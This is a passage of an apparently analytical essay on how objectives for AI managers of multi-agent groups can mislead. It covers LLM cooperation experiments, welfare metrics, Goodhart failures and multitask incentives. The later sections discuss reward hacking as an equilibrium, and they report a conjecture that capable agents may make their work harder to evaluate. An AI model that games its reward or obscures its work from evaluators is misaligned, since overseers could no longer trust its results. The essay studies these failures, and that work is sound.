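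Now suppose instead that agents become more cooperative when a larger share of their neighbours cooperates. A defector sees 80% cooperation when everyone is linked, 100% when it is attached to the core, and none after a split. When the defectors are attached, each cooperator in the core sees 85% cooperation, compared with 100% if the cooperators had a separate group. Attaching the defectors therefore gives cooperators less protection in exchange for a chance of winning the defectors over, and this worked in McKee and colleagues' groups.

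### Separating what agents can see

Information can also split a group. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari ran six games in which ten copies of a small language model, qwen2.5:7b, always played together. Without observation links, an agent knew its own history and an anonymous summary of the last round. Each link also showed it one particular agent's past actions, but not that agent's earnings.

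The paper speaks of a manager who designs these links, but nobody trained one. Ilami and Heydari chose the networks themselves and ran 1,080 games in all, with 12 runs per condition. To study the amount of information, they added between 0 and 90 random observation links, where 90 means that everyone observes everyone. Discounted total payoffs changed as follows:

| Game | No observation | Full observation |
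|---|---|---|
| Trying an unknown option that may pay more | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Choosing numbers that add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt, which pays most if all ten take part | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Public goods with a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| A bar that is pleasant only if fewer than seven go | 192 | 125 |

Observation helped or, in the stag hunt, showed no significant trend in the first three games, where the behaviour that attracts an individual also tends to suit the group. It hurt in the other three, where agents could free-ride or crowd one another out. Welfare did not change steadily with the number of links. In the threshold game, for example, it fell, recovered almost fully at 70 links and then dropped to its lowest level.

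In the public-goods game, each agent gets 20 tokens per round and can put any number of them into a shared pool. Each token in the pool pays 0.5 to each of the ten agents, so for every token contributed, the giver loses half a token and the group gains four. Total payoff depends only on contributions, so contributions can be calculated from the scores. On an average that gives early rounds more weight, agents contributed about 13 of their 20 tokens without observation and about 6 with full observation. The score fell when cooperation fell, so the measure did not fail in this game.

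Agents adjusted their contributions towards those they observed. An agent's next contribution rose by about 0.38 tokens for each extra token contributed, on average, by the agents it could see. In this population, such copying mainly spread low contributions, though it could in principle spread generosity too.

Ilami and Heydari then compared four network designs, each with 40 observation links: a "barbell" of two tightly knit communities joined by a bridge, a network with hubs, one in which everyone had the same number of links, and one in which information mixed quickly across the whole group. In all three games with free-riding or crowding, the hub network had the highest welfare and the barbell had the lowest, 13% to 33% below the hub network. In the public-goods game, agents gave about 7 tokens in the barbell and about 12 in the hub network.

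Ilami and Heydari explain this by saying that each community settles into its own poor pattern of behaviour, and the bridge carries too little outside information to correct it. The result for the public-goods game is strong, but the other two are less clear. In the threshold game, the barbell scored 3,110 and the network with equal numbers of links scored 3,135, a gap far smaller than the margin of error. Random networks with 40 links did no better, at 3,057. Slow mixing between communities can't fully explain the results, because the network with equal numbers of links mixed information fastest by Ilami and Heydari's own measure, yet came second to last in both the threshold and the bar game.

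### Why clusters could not help the language models

Evolutionary models predict that clusters protect cooperators, and Ilami and Heydari describe the barbell's poor result as a reversal of that prediction. They attribute the reversal to how their agents adapt. In evolutionary models, successful strategies spread because they earn more. The language-model agents saw only actions, so a generous community's higher earnings could not lead others to imitate it.

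A second difference may matter just as much. The barbell separated what the agents saw, but they all still contributed to one shared pool. If five agents contribute all 20 of their tokens to that pool and the other five contribute none, the contributors earn 50 each and the free-riders 70. If the two groups were separate communities with their own pools, and every token still paid 0.5 to each member, the contributors would still earn 50 but the free-riders only 20. Clustering protects cooperators in the evolutionary models because they keep the benefits of cooperation among themselves. In Ilami and Heydari's games those benefits always reached everyone, so even agents that copied the highest earners would have learned to free-ride.

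The experiment is therefore good evidence that splitting up information can spread free-riding, but it used a single small model and provides only weak evidence about splitting up the interactions themselves. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* found large differences between older models when agents did play only with their neighbours. People in such fixed networks keep cooperating if b/c is greater than the number of neighbours. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the network. GPT-4 cooperated more in sparse networks than in dense ones, but in a direct comparison it cooperated more with randomly changing partners than with fixed neighbours, whereas people did the opposite.

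### A trained manager that controls information

A manager trained to control information did better than any fixed policy. Chen, Ilami and colleagues (*Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, 2024) put 20 copies of Llama 3 70B in random networks, where they played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours for 20 rounds. The links stayed fixed during each game. In every round, the manager decided how much each agent learned about the past, and its reward was the discounted sum of everyone's payoffs.

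| Information that agents received | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|
| The pair's last moves | 80% |
| Last moves, plus how often the agent and its neighbours had cooperated | 88% |
| Last moves, plus how often each of the two players had cooperated | 4% |
| Chosen by the manager in each round | 100% |

The plain sum of points was a safe measure in this game because the links were fixed. Two cooperators earn 6 points between them, a cooperator and a defector earn 5, and two defectors earn 2, so any switch to cooperation raises the total.

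Showing agents a partner's individual record had much the same effect as ostracism, without cutting any links. Chen and colleagues explain the collapse to 4% by saying that long memories make agents less forgiving. Agents that saw only the last moves always cooperated after mutual cooperation and about half the time after mutual defection, so pairs that started badly had repeated chances to recover. Son and colleagues let their agents choose partners. When agents could see who their opponent was but only its last action, mutual cooperation fell below 30%, because defectors learned to pick out unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliated. It stayed above 50% when agents could see five or ten past actions.

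Chen and colleagues' agents cooperated more when they knew how their neighbourhood had behaved, but observing others reduced cooperation in Ilami and Heydari's public-goods game. One likely reason is that an agent playing in pairs can respond to a particular defector and keep cooperating with everyone else, whereas an agent contributing to a shared pool can only punish a free-rider by giving less, which also hurts all the others. The two studies also used different models, so this explanation is a guess.

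Chen and colleagues ran only ten games per condition, and they had adjusted the prompts until the agents behaved plausibly. One change in wording shifted the agents' first move from always defecting to cooperating half the time. The journal version, *Adaptive Information Modulation* (Chen, Ilami and colleagues, 2026), presents the method as a way to promote cooperation without changing payoffs or the network of interactions. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) adds that such a manager learns before deployment and then follows a fixed policy that responds to the situation, so it does not need to keep learning.

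### When a manager raises its score by splitting a group

Separation was probably the right policy for agents like Chen and Heydari's, because attaching defectors to a core of cooperators would have failed with them. In the 16-player example, each cooperator in the core would score −13.5 under Chen and Heydari's payoffs and each attached defector would score 0, so any cooperator that compared itself with a defector would defect.

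This becomes a problem if the same manager then works with agents that respond to what they see. It would separate the defectors because that is what it learned, and using the plain sum of payoffs as its objective would not correct it. With Chen and Heydari's payoffs, going from the split with one bridge (−106) to the arrangement with attached defectors (−162) lowers the total by 56 points per round. If all four defectors then became cooperators, the total would be −90, which is 16 points per round better than the split. If winning them over took five rounds, the manager would need another 17 or 18 rounds to make up the loss, even without discounting. With McKee and colleagues' payoffs, the same move raises the total from 6.6 to 7.8 immediately, and to 9 once the defectors have become cooperators.

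Designers can check how much of a manager's gain comes from changed behaviour by scoring all agents' final choices on the original links. In the example, the split with one bridge raises the plain sum from −294 to −106, but the final choices still score −294 on the original links, so the whole gain comes from removing links. This check does not show whether the split prevented a decline in cooperation. To test that, designers need to compare the number of cooperators with the number in a group whose links nobody changes, like McKee and colleagues' static networks.

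## Would a different measure of welfare do better?

Total payoff is a misleading measure for a manager that can cut links, but it worked well in an experiment where the manager could only divide a shared resource. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a manager to maximise the combined earnings of four people. Groups earned more under this manager than under any of three fixed rules, and more of them finished with nobody shut out. Whether total payoff or any alternative measure is safe may therefore depend on what the manager can control.

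### Total payoff in a shared pool

Each group starts with a pool of 200 units. In every round, the manager divides the pool among the four players and may hold some of it back. Players keep part of their share as earnings and return the rest, which grows by 40% before it re-enters the pool. The pool cannot exceed 200 units, and it cannot recover once it is empty. If everyone keeps 29% of what they receive, a full pool stays full. Anyone who keeps more earns more in that round but leaves less for the group later.

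Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the players in 537 earlier games, and then trained the manager on these simulated players. In the main experiment, 160 new groups of people played 40 rounds each, with 40 groups per condition:

| How the pool was shared | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 2 (5%) | 2 (5%) | About 0.1 |
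| Half equally, half by contribution | 12 (30%) | 12 (30%) | About 0.1 |
| In proportion to contributions | 24 (60%) | 0 | Just under 0.4 |
| By the trained manager | 26 (65%) | 22 (55%) | Just over 0.2 |

The figure of 22 games in the last row is a correction. Koster and colleagues write that 65% of the manager's 40 games lasted to the end and that "55% of these" kept all four players. But 65% of 40 is 26, and 55% of 26 is 14.3, which is not a whole number. The 55% almost certainly refers to all 40 games, since that gives exactly 22. In that case, 22 of the 26 games that lasted to the end kept all four players.

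Proportional sharing kept the pool from running out almost as often, but in every game where the pool lasted, at least one player had dropped out. Someone who returns nothing receives nothing in the next round and so has nothing to return, which means one selfish move shuts them out for good. The trained manager also cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds before making them a generous offer. It shared more equally when the pool was fuller. Koster and colleagues report that the trained manager's groups earned about 150% more than those under proportional sharing, the best of the fixed rules.

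Nothing in the manager's reward told it to keep four players. These are three ways in which 40 rounds could go, with players in the last two cases keeping exactly two sevenths of what they receive:

| | Total | Worst-off player | Gini | Total × (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four keep everything in round 1 | 200 | 50 | 0 | 200 |
| One player gets the whole pool every round | 2,286 | 0 | 0.75 | 571 |
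| All four get equal shares every round | 2,286 | 571 | 0 | 2,286 |

The total is the same whether one player has the pool or four players share it. The first case occurs in a simulated game that Koster and colleagues use to illustrate proportional sharing, where three players drop out and the fourth keeps the pool going alone. That player no longer faces a dilemma, because nobody else can take what they leave in the pool.

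A manager that maximised the total could therefore have chosen a single recipient. Perhaps it didn't because the game would then have depended on one person's restraint, whereas four players can make up for each other's lapses. If so, equality was a by-product of how the players behaved, as it was in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, where the manager was rewarded only for average resources.

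A later experiment shows that equality can change while total payoff stays about the same. Koster and colleagues had turned the manager's policy into a simple rule that people could understand. A fraction (R/200)²² of the pool, where R is the pool's size, is divided equally, and the rest goes to players in proportion to their contributions. A full pool is shared equally, but the fraction shared equally falls to about half when the pool is 97% full and about a tenth when it is 90% full. Groups earned about the same under this rule as under the original manager, but their earnings were more equal.

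The researchers then retrained the manager on simulated players based on 990 games and compared it with the simple rule, using 80 groups for each. Groups earned more under the retrained manager, but earnings were again more equal under the simple rule. Players rated the simple rule as fairer and were keener to play with it again. The instructions may explain part of this preference, because they told players under the rule how it worked but told players under the manager only that it aimed to make all players as much money as possible. Still, if the designers cared about equality at all, they could not tell which was better from the manager's higher score alone.

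### Equality and the worst-off

The lowest Gini coefficients in the first experiment came from the conditions in which most pools ran dry. Under equal sharing, 38 of 40 pools ran dry, yet the coefficient was about half that under the trained manager. Koster and colleagues explain that inequality is lowest after a collapse because nobody gets anything. Minimising the Gini coefficient would not have rewarded a manager for sustaining the pool. Emptying it in round 1 gives a coefficient of 0, the lowest possible, and so do 40 rounds of equal shares, even though they earn the players more than 11 times as much.

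The relation between equality and total payoff also differed between proportional sharing and the trained manager, so a designer can't measure it once and rely on it. Among proportional games that lasted to the end, groups with higher earnings tended to be less equal, with a correlation of 0.69 between earnings and the Gini coefficient. A designer who saw only these games would conclude that equality reduces earnings. Among the trained manager's surviving games, the correlation was −0.5, so richer groups tended to be more equal.

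Maximising the payoff of the worst-off player avoids both mistakes in the pool game, because it ranks equal shares first, the collapse second and the single recipient last. It does not solve the problem of links, though, because a missing link still counts as 0 whichever agent's payoff the manager uses. With Chen and Heydari's payoffs, each of 20 fully linked cooperators scores −9.5, while a defector with three defecting neighbours scores −9. A chain of defectors therefore beats the complete network of cooperators on this measure too, provided no defector has more than three links.

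Multiplying the total by one minus the Gini coefficient, as the AI Economist did when it set taxes, also ranks equal shares first in the pool game. But it ranks the single recipient (571) above the collapse (200), while the worst-off measure ranks them the other way round. The product stays the same if equality doubles and the total halves, but a different formula would weigh the two differently.

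### The cooperation rate

The obvious reward for a manager meant to promote cooperation is the number of cooperators, but this doesn't measure whether they are connected to other agents. Chen and Heydari's agents change type only by copying a neighbour, so a manager free to disconnect the network could maintain the number of cooperators by cutting them off from everyone.

It also leaves out what cooperation costs. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, study an institution that pays agents to cooperate. All *N* agents play a game with one another in which a cooperator pays *c* to give the other player *b*, and each agent's payoff is its average over these games. The institution spends θ (theta) on each cooperator in every round, of which the cooperator receives *a*θ. If *a* is below 1, some of the money is lost on the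 way, for example to administration. With *i* cooperators, the group's total payoff minus the institution's spending is

W = i × [b − c − (1 − a)θ]

Each cooperator adds *b* − *c* to welfare, less the part of the payment that gets lost. Agents tend to copy those who earn more, and the parameter β sets how strong this tendency is. If agents rarely change their behaviour at random, the long-run cooperation rate is

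1 / (1 + exp[−β(N − 1)(aθ − c − b/(N − 1))])

This rate rises with θ and never comes down again. A manager that maximised cooperation would always gain, if only slightly, by paying more. Welfare behaves differently. Suppose there are 100 agents, with *b* = 2, *c* = 1, *a* = 0.8 and β = 1, so that an agent copies someone who earns one point more with a probability of 73%. The two formulas then give:

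| Spent per cooperator (θ) | Cooperation rate | Welfare per agent and round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1.28 | 59% | 0.44 |
| 1.35 | 99.7% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 |
| 6 | 100% | −0.20 |

Welfare is highest when the payment is about 1.35. Raising the payment to 2 gets the last 0.3% to cooperate but reduces the group's welfare by about 18%. At 5, the losses cancel out all the gains from cooperation, and above that the group would be better off if everyone defected and nobody paid.

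These welfare figures describe the long run, in which nearly everyone behaves the same way most of the time. Nguyen and colleagues instead add up welfare from the moment one agent deviates until everyone behaves alike again, which leaves out all the rounds in which everyone cooperates or everyone defects. They also give equal weight to deviations from full cooperation and from full defection, even if the group is rarely in one of those states.

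This makes the score a questionable measure of welfare. If agents always copy the higher earner, the formulas give a score of about 25,900 with no payments and about 22,500 with a payment of 1.35, even though almost everyone defects in the long run without payments and almost everyone cooperates with a payment of 1.35. The score peaks at about 39,000, close to a payment of 1.28. Around that point neither type has much of an advantage, so the population takes longest to settle and the sum covers more rounds. An institution that maximised this score would be rewarded partly for making the population take longer to settle. The finding that an institution can pay too much holds on either measure, but the score is a poor guide to whether it should pay at all.

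The score leaves out rounds of full cooperation, which also counts against punishment. Nguyen and colleagues find that punishing defectors is usually not worth the cost, and they had to make the benefit of cooperation 25 times its cost to get an example where it was. But once everyone cooperates, a threat of punishment costs nothing because there is nobody to punish, while rewards still have to go to every cooperator in every round. This doesn't prove that punishment is better. Han and colleagues averaged over all states of the population and still found that institutional rewards produced positive welfare across a much wider range of payments than punishment did.

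Two other papers distinguish cooperation from welfare. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) compares eight policies for deciding which cooperative agents to support: plain cooperators, those who also reward others, those who also punish defectors, or some combination. Supporting punishers kept cooperation highest but destroyed more value than it created. Supporting plain cooperators did not raise welfare, because defectors exploited them. In *Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026), populations of two groups had higher welfare than uniform ones, but also a wider gap between cooperation and welfare.

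Paying too little can also be a mistake. In one simulation in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, 10,000 agents sat on a grid and played with their four nearest neighbours. The institution paid only cooperators who had fewer than three cooperating neighbours. Among the policies that brought cooperation above 90%, the one with the lowest total cost paid about 2.6 per agent, and the one with the highest welfare paid about 3.0. No money was lost in this simulation, so the higher payment raised welfare only by changing behaviour. An institution that aimed for 90% cooperation at the lowest cost would have chosen the lower payment and missed this gain.

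### Composite scores and their exchange rates

Designers who care about several outcomes can add them up into one score. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, using six language-model agents in a simulated world of 36 squares. The manager influences the agents through a set of written rules, called a constitution. A language model repeatedly rewrote the rules, and a search program kept the versions that scored best. The agents received no further training.

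The agents form two teams of three, which gather wood, stone and gems for two building projects over 40 turns. In each turn, an agent can do one thing, such as move, gather, deposit, attack, steal or send a message. After every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has deposited the least. The score is

S = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Productivity is the share of projects completed, survival is the share of agents alive at the end, and conflict is a measure of aggressive actions. Each ranges from 0 to 1. Negative scores count as 0. The Overseer removes four of the six agents whatever they do, so survival cannot exceed one third and the score cannot exceed 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

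Kumar and colleagues compared the evolved rules with three other sets, running each ten times:

| Rules | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score | Productive actions | Social actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard, look after yourself | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 37.5% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 | 24.8% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 | 36.7% | 54.7% |
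| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 | 84.1% | 0.9% |

The evolved rules reach 93% of the highest possible score. The first is to deposit needed resources immediately, and the last is to avoid aggression unless attacked.

The weights in such a score determine how much of one outcome makes up for the loss of another. Losing a third of the agents lowers the score by 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.10, which a 20-percentage-point rise in productivity or a 50-point fall in conflict would exactly offset. Only two agents can be alive at the end, so losing a third of the agents means losing everyone who is left. Rules under which both died but the projects were 91% complete would score 0.455, slightly higher than the 0.45 for rules under which both lived and the projects were 70% complete.

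Few designers would knowingly accept that trade. It never arose in the search, because survival was 33% under every set of rules except the hostile one. The evolved rules won on productivity alone, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the search would have handled a conflict between the parts of the score.

Kumar and colleagues tried 27 combinations of weights to check whether the weights mattered. The evolved rules always came first, the "helpful, harmless and honest" rules second and the hostile rules last. But no set of positive weights could have changed this order, because the evolved rules did at least as well as the helpful ones on all three parts of the score, and the helpful rules beat the hostile ones on all three. A stronger check would repeat the search under different weights to see whether it finds different rules.

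The formula omits some of what the designers wanted. Kumar and colleagues define success as completing both projects with at least one agent from each team alive, but the score is the same whether the two survivors come from different teams or the same one. They also object to using total deposits as a measure, partly because it would not penalise a group in which one agent does all the work, but their own score has no term for that either.

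### Is less communication a loss?

Kumar and colleagues' score does not include communication, which almost disappeared under the evolved rules. Under the "helpful, harmless and honest" rules, 62.2% of actions were social, mostly communication, compared with 0.9% under the evolved rules. Each message takes a turn that an agent could use to gather or deposit, so a search that rewards only output would tend to remove messages unless they raise output by more than the lost turn would have.

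That probably did not hurt the agents in this game. They gain nothing from talking itself, and many of the messages seem to have been useless. Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that decides it should help its team, then broadcasts its location instead of depositing. They argue that shared rules can replace messages, because an agent that knows the rules can predict what its teammates will do.

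The figures only partly support this explanation. For each percentage point of actions that went into productive work, agents completed about 1.2 percentage points of the projects under the helpful rules, 1.4 under Claude's and 1.1 under the evolved rules. The evolved rules made agents work much more, but did not make each working turn more effective. Output per working turn was highest under Claude's rules, where more than half of the actions were social. Messages may therefore have helped somewhat, but not enough to justify their number. The comparison is rough, since the last parts of a project may be harder to finish. An experiment that limited messages without changing the other rules would give a clearer answer.

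Silence could be more harmful outside this game. Agents see only the squares around them, so if conditions changed, they would depend on others to tell them. Kumar and colleagues have not tested whether the evolved rules work in other environments. People who supervise a group of agents may also want messages as a record of what the agents are trying to do.

Adding a reward for each message to the score would encourage the kind of chatter that held back output under the helpful rules. It would also require another exchange rate, between messages and finished buildings. Designers would do better to reward what messages are meant to achieve, such as teammates learning about a new cluster of resources in time.

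### Votes

Designers can also let the people affected choose the exchange rates. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, three years before the experiment with the shared pool. Four players each received coins in every round and could put some into a joint fund, which grew by 60%. A manager then divided the fund among them. One player always received 10 coins per round, and the other three all received the same amount, between 2 and 10. After ten rounds under each of two managers, players voted for the one they wanted for a final set of rounds.

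The trained manager learned to maximise the votes of simulated players. It then faced three fixed rules in votes by real people:

| Rival rule | Share of votes for the trained manager |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% (513 of 776) |
| Each player gets back their own contribution plus growth | 60.8% (450 of 740) |
| Shares depend on the fraction of their coins that players contribute | 54.5% (951 of 1,744) |

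Its policy was closest to the last of these rules, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. When endowments were most unequal, with 10 coins for one player and 2 for each of the others, the program had no reliable advantage over that rule and received 47.4% of the votes. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players as managers for about an hour and paid them £2 per vote, but 62.4% of voters preferred the program.

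During training, the manager maximised predicted votes rather than real ones. In pilot games, the best predictor of how people voted was how much they received from the fund relative to their endowment, so the simulated players voted on that basis. If a player is choosing between two equally good managers, one extra coin from a manager raises its chance of getting the player's vote from 50% to 67% if the player's endowment is 2 coins, but only to about 53.5% if it is 10. The manager could therefore win more support by giving a coin to a poorer player than to a richer one. Any error in this model of voting would have carried over into the manager's policy, although the policy did win the real votes.

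Even a perfect count of votes leaves out how much people gain or lose. Three players who each gain one coin can outvote a fourth who loses ten, leaving the group seven coins worse off. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective.

One of their experiments shows that a majority can lose out when a manager neglects a minority whose contributions it needs. They trained a second manager on simulated players who maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, this manager paid most of the fund to the three poorer players and neglected the richer one. Real players in the richer role soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the poorer players suffered too. Overall, 57.2% of voters preferred the manager trained on imitations of people.

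The richer player had some protection because the others needed that player's contributions. A minority with nothing to withhold would lack this protection. The game also didn't allow anyone to be expelled. A manager that can expel people could raise its share of the vote by removing those who would vote against it, unless they keep their votes after they leave.

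## What happens when the agents adapt to what the manager rewards?

Agents with their own aims can learn what a manager rewards and supply more of it, whether or not that serves the designers' goal. Chen and Heydari's imitating agents could not do this, but people can, and so can programs that learn from their own rewards. This can be useful, since a manager that rewards cooperation relies on the agents to respond. But agents may also raise the measure in ways the designers never thought of.

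### Adversarial Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failure adversarial Goodhart. Optimising a measure gives others a reason to tie their own goals to it, which weakens its link with the original goal. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* lists four forms:

- Adversarial misalignment: an agent acts first, knowing how the manager will select. Some electricity grids use a program that sets prices and output by known criteria. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the owner of a power plant can time its maintenance to shift those prices, as Enron legally did.
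- Campbell's law, here in a narrower sense than usual: an agent chooses what to aim for so that the manager's own selection helps it.
- The cobra effect: the manager pays for the measure, and agents produce it in a way that does not serve the goal. A manager that pays for every cooperative act may get a great many trivial ones.
- The non-causal cobra effect: the payment does make agents pursue the measure, but they push it so far that it stops tracking the goal. Agents paid for links might add them until the network is too dense for cooperation.

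An agent may need to do very little, as a model of the second form in Manheim's paper shows. Suppose a manager picks the network with the highest measure M = G + X, where X is an error of +1 or −1. One agent has its own goal, which each network either meets or does not. G is the same for every network, and the four combinations of error (+1 or −1) and goal (met or unmet) are equally common. The manager therefore picks a network with an error of +1, which meets the agent's goal half the time.

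Now suppose the agent can first rule out two of the four kinds of network: those that meet its goal but have an error of −1, and those that fail its goal but have an error of +1. This doesn't help the agent directly, because only one of the two remaining kinds meets its goal. But the manager then picks the kind with an error of +1, which now always meets the agent's goal. Manheim calls the agent's choice "purely parasitic", since it helps the agent only because of what the manager does next.

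### Five failures among several agents

Manheim also describes five failures that can occur when several agents optimise at once. Each is easy to picture in a managed group:

- Accidental steering: agents together change the system in a way that at least one of them did not expect. Suppose 32 agents have 4.5 links each on average, and a manager pays each of them to add one. A single new link raises the average by about 0.06. All 32 raise it to 6.5, past the six or so at which most of Son and colleagues' random networks fell into defection.
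- Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. Suppose a manager divides a pool between two agents in proportion to how often they ask, and each has ten turns for asking and working. They get half each whether both ask once or both ask five times, but the first leaves 18 turns for work and the second only 10.
- Adversarial optimisation: one agent takes advantage of the weak spots in another's model. If a manager gives extra links to cooperators but judges behaviour poorly in crowded parts of the network, defectors who gather there may receive links meant for cooperators.
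- False or filtered inputs: agents supply false evidence or hold back true evidence. In a group with payoffs of 1, 2, 5 and 16, the mean is 6. If the two poorest agents stop reporting, the manager sees a mean of 10.5.
- Goal co-option: someone alters the manager's reward, its output or the data it depends on. In the earlier comparison of two outcomes for four agents, equal weights favoured outcome B and doubling the first two agents' weights favoured outcome A. If the first agent could edit the weights, it could raise its own payoff from 1 to 4.

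The first two can occur without ill will, even among agents that share a goal. Manheim considers the list conceptually complete, but most of the examples involve two parties, and it leaves out cases where agents work together to manipulate a system.

The paper supports the list with toy models and real cases, not experiments. In one case, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. Manheim argues that such failures are unavoidable in complex systems because every agent has to work with a simplified model of the others. This is a good reason to expect some errors, but designers can't use it to predict how large they will be.

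### When safe actions add up to a collapse

Manheim's threshold model shows how accidental steering can ruin a goal that all agents share. Each agent i controls one variable, xᵢ, and its measure is simply Mᵢ = xᵢ. The goal depends on the sum of all the variables:

G = a + Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ ≤ T, and G = a − Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ > T

Here a is a constant and T is the threshold. Agents cannot see one another's variables. With four agents, a = 20 and T = 10, the results are:

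| Each agent's push (its own measure) | Sum | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 8 | 28 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 |

A push of 3 is harmless if the other agents do nothing, since the sum is then only 3, so a designer who tested each agent separately would find nothing wrong. But suppose all four are at 2 and move to 3 one after another. The goal rises from 28 to 29 and then 30, then falls to 9 and 8. The third agent causes the collapse by making the same move that raised the goal when the first two made it.

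Overfishing can work like this when each fleet sees only the fish in its own region. A manager that observes the whole group has an advantage because it can see the sum, but it will stay within the limit only if its reward includes the goal. If its reward is the total of the agents' own measures, it will choose a sum of 12 over a sum of 10.

### Why effort moves to what is measured

Agents can also damage a goal without crossing any threshold, by neglecting whatever the manager does not reward. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) makes this argument about employees. It argues that employers may do best to pay fixed wages, even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses, because most jobs consist of several tasks and a bonus for one draws effort away from the others.

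VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of teachers, who spend less time on things that are harder to measure if they get a bonus for test results. A school may therefore do better to pay a plain salary. It could also split the job between one teacher who concentrates on test scores and earns a bonus, and another who does the rest for a salary.

In a managed group, the same problem can arise at two levels. Members may neglect what the manager doesn't reward, and the manager may neglect what its designers left out of the welfare measure. Kumar and colleagues' agents were nearly silent under the evolved rules, which fits this pattern.

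### Does the argument apply to every AI agent?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask argument to AI agents. They conclude that any optimised agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation does not cover, however its developers trained it. They start from five assumptions:

1. Quality has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
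2. The evaluation captures fewer dimensions than quality has.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent's resources are limited.
5. When an agent can use several tools, at least a fixed share of the possible pairs of tools adds a new dimension of quality.

They also assume that the agent behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the quality it produces in each dimension, with diminishing returns to effort. If the principal (the person it works for) gives a dimension the weight w and the evaluation rewards it with weight r, the agent's own weight is

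λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured dimension, and (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one

The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the principal's real objective, drives the agent's behaviour. Designers could estimate it by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation.

Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between gathering resources, which the manager measures, and warning teammates of danger, which it does not. Both matter equally, with all weights equal to 1, and quality is the square root of effort. The best division is 50 and 50, but the agent chooses differently:

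| λ | Effort on gathering | Effort on warnings | Measured quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 9.95 | 10.95 |

As λ rises, the measure improves but the total value falls. Wang and Huang prove that some value is always lost in their model if λ is above 0 and the evaluation misses at least one dimension entirely. The loss is smaller if the dimensions overlap, for example if gathering also helps an agent notice danger.

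The conclusion is broader than the proof, which assumes that the evaluation rewards some dimensions and ignores others. An evaluation can also combine all of them into one score. Wang and Huang reply that a single score lets the agent improve in only one direction. But if the score weighs every dimension as the principal does, that is the direction the principal wants. A welfare measure therefore fails if it leaves something out or gives it the wrong weight, not merely because it is a single number.

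Their second main result is that quality has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions for an agent with T tools, where α is the share of tool pairs that interact. If α is 0.2, ten tools give at least 19 dimensions and 100 tools give at least 1,090. An evaluation that covers one dimension per tool would cover at most 53% of the dimensions with ten tools and 9% with 100. The number of relationships in a group grows in the same way, from 190 pairs among 20 agents to 4,950 among 100.

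Wang and Huang's first result shows only that some distortion exists. They infer that it must grow as coverage shrinks, but in their own model it can shrink. With λ = 0.5, measuring one of two equally important dimensions loses about 5% of the value the agent could have produced. Measuring one of 100 loses only about 0.5%, because the agent puts just 4% of its effort into that dimension. But if the reward for that dimension is also a hundred times larger, the agent puts 99% of its effort there and about 80% of the value is lost. The size of the reward therefore matters as much as the number of unmeasured dimensions.

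The index that Wang and Huang propose for predicting distortions can also mislead designers. It divides the agent's weight for each dimension by the principal's, and they state that an agent puts too much effort into a dimension if its index is above 1. Suppose three dimensions matter equally, and the evaluation rewards them with weights of 1.2, 3 and 0. With λ = 0.5, the indices are 1.1, 2 and 0.5, and the agent spends 22%, 73% and 5% of its effort on them. The first dimension has an index above 1 but gets less than the third of the effort it should, because the agent spends so much on the second.

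The model has one principal, one agent and a single period, and Wang and Huang report no experiments. They suggest testing whether the same AI model does worse on unmeasured dimensions when it has more tools. They also conjecture, without a full proof, that sufficiently capable agents will start putting effort into making their work harder to evaluate.

### Workers who varied their incomes to pay less tax

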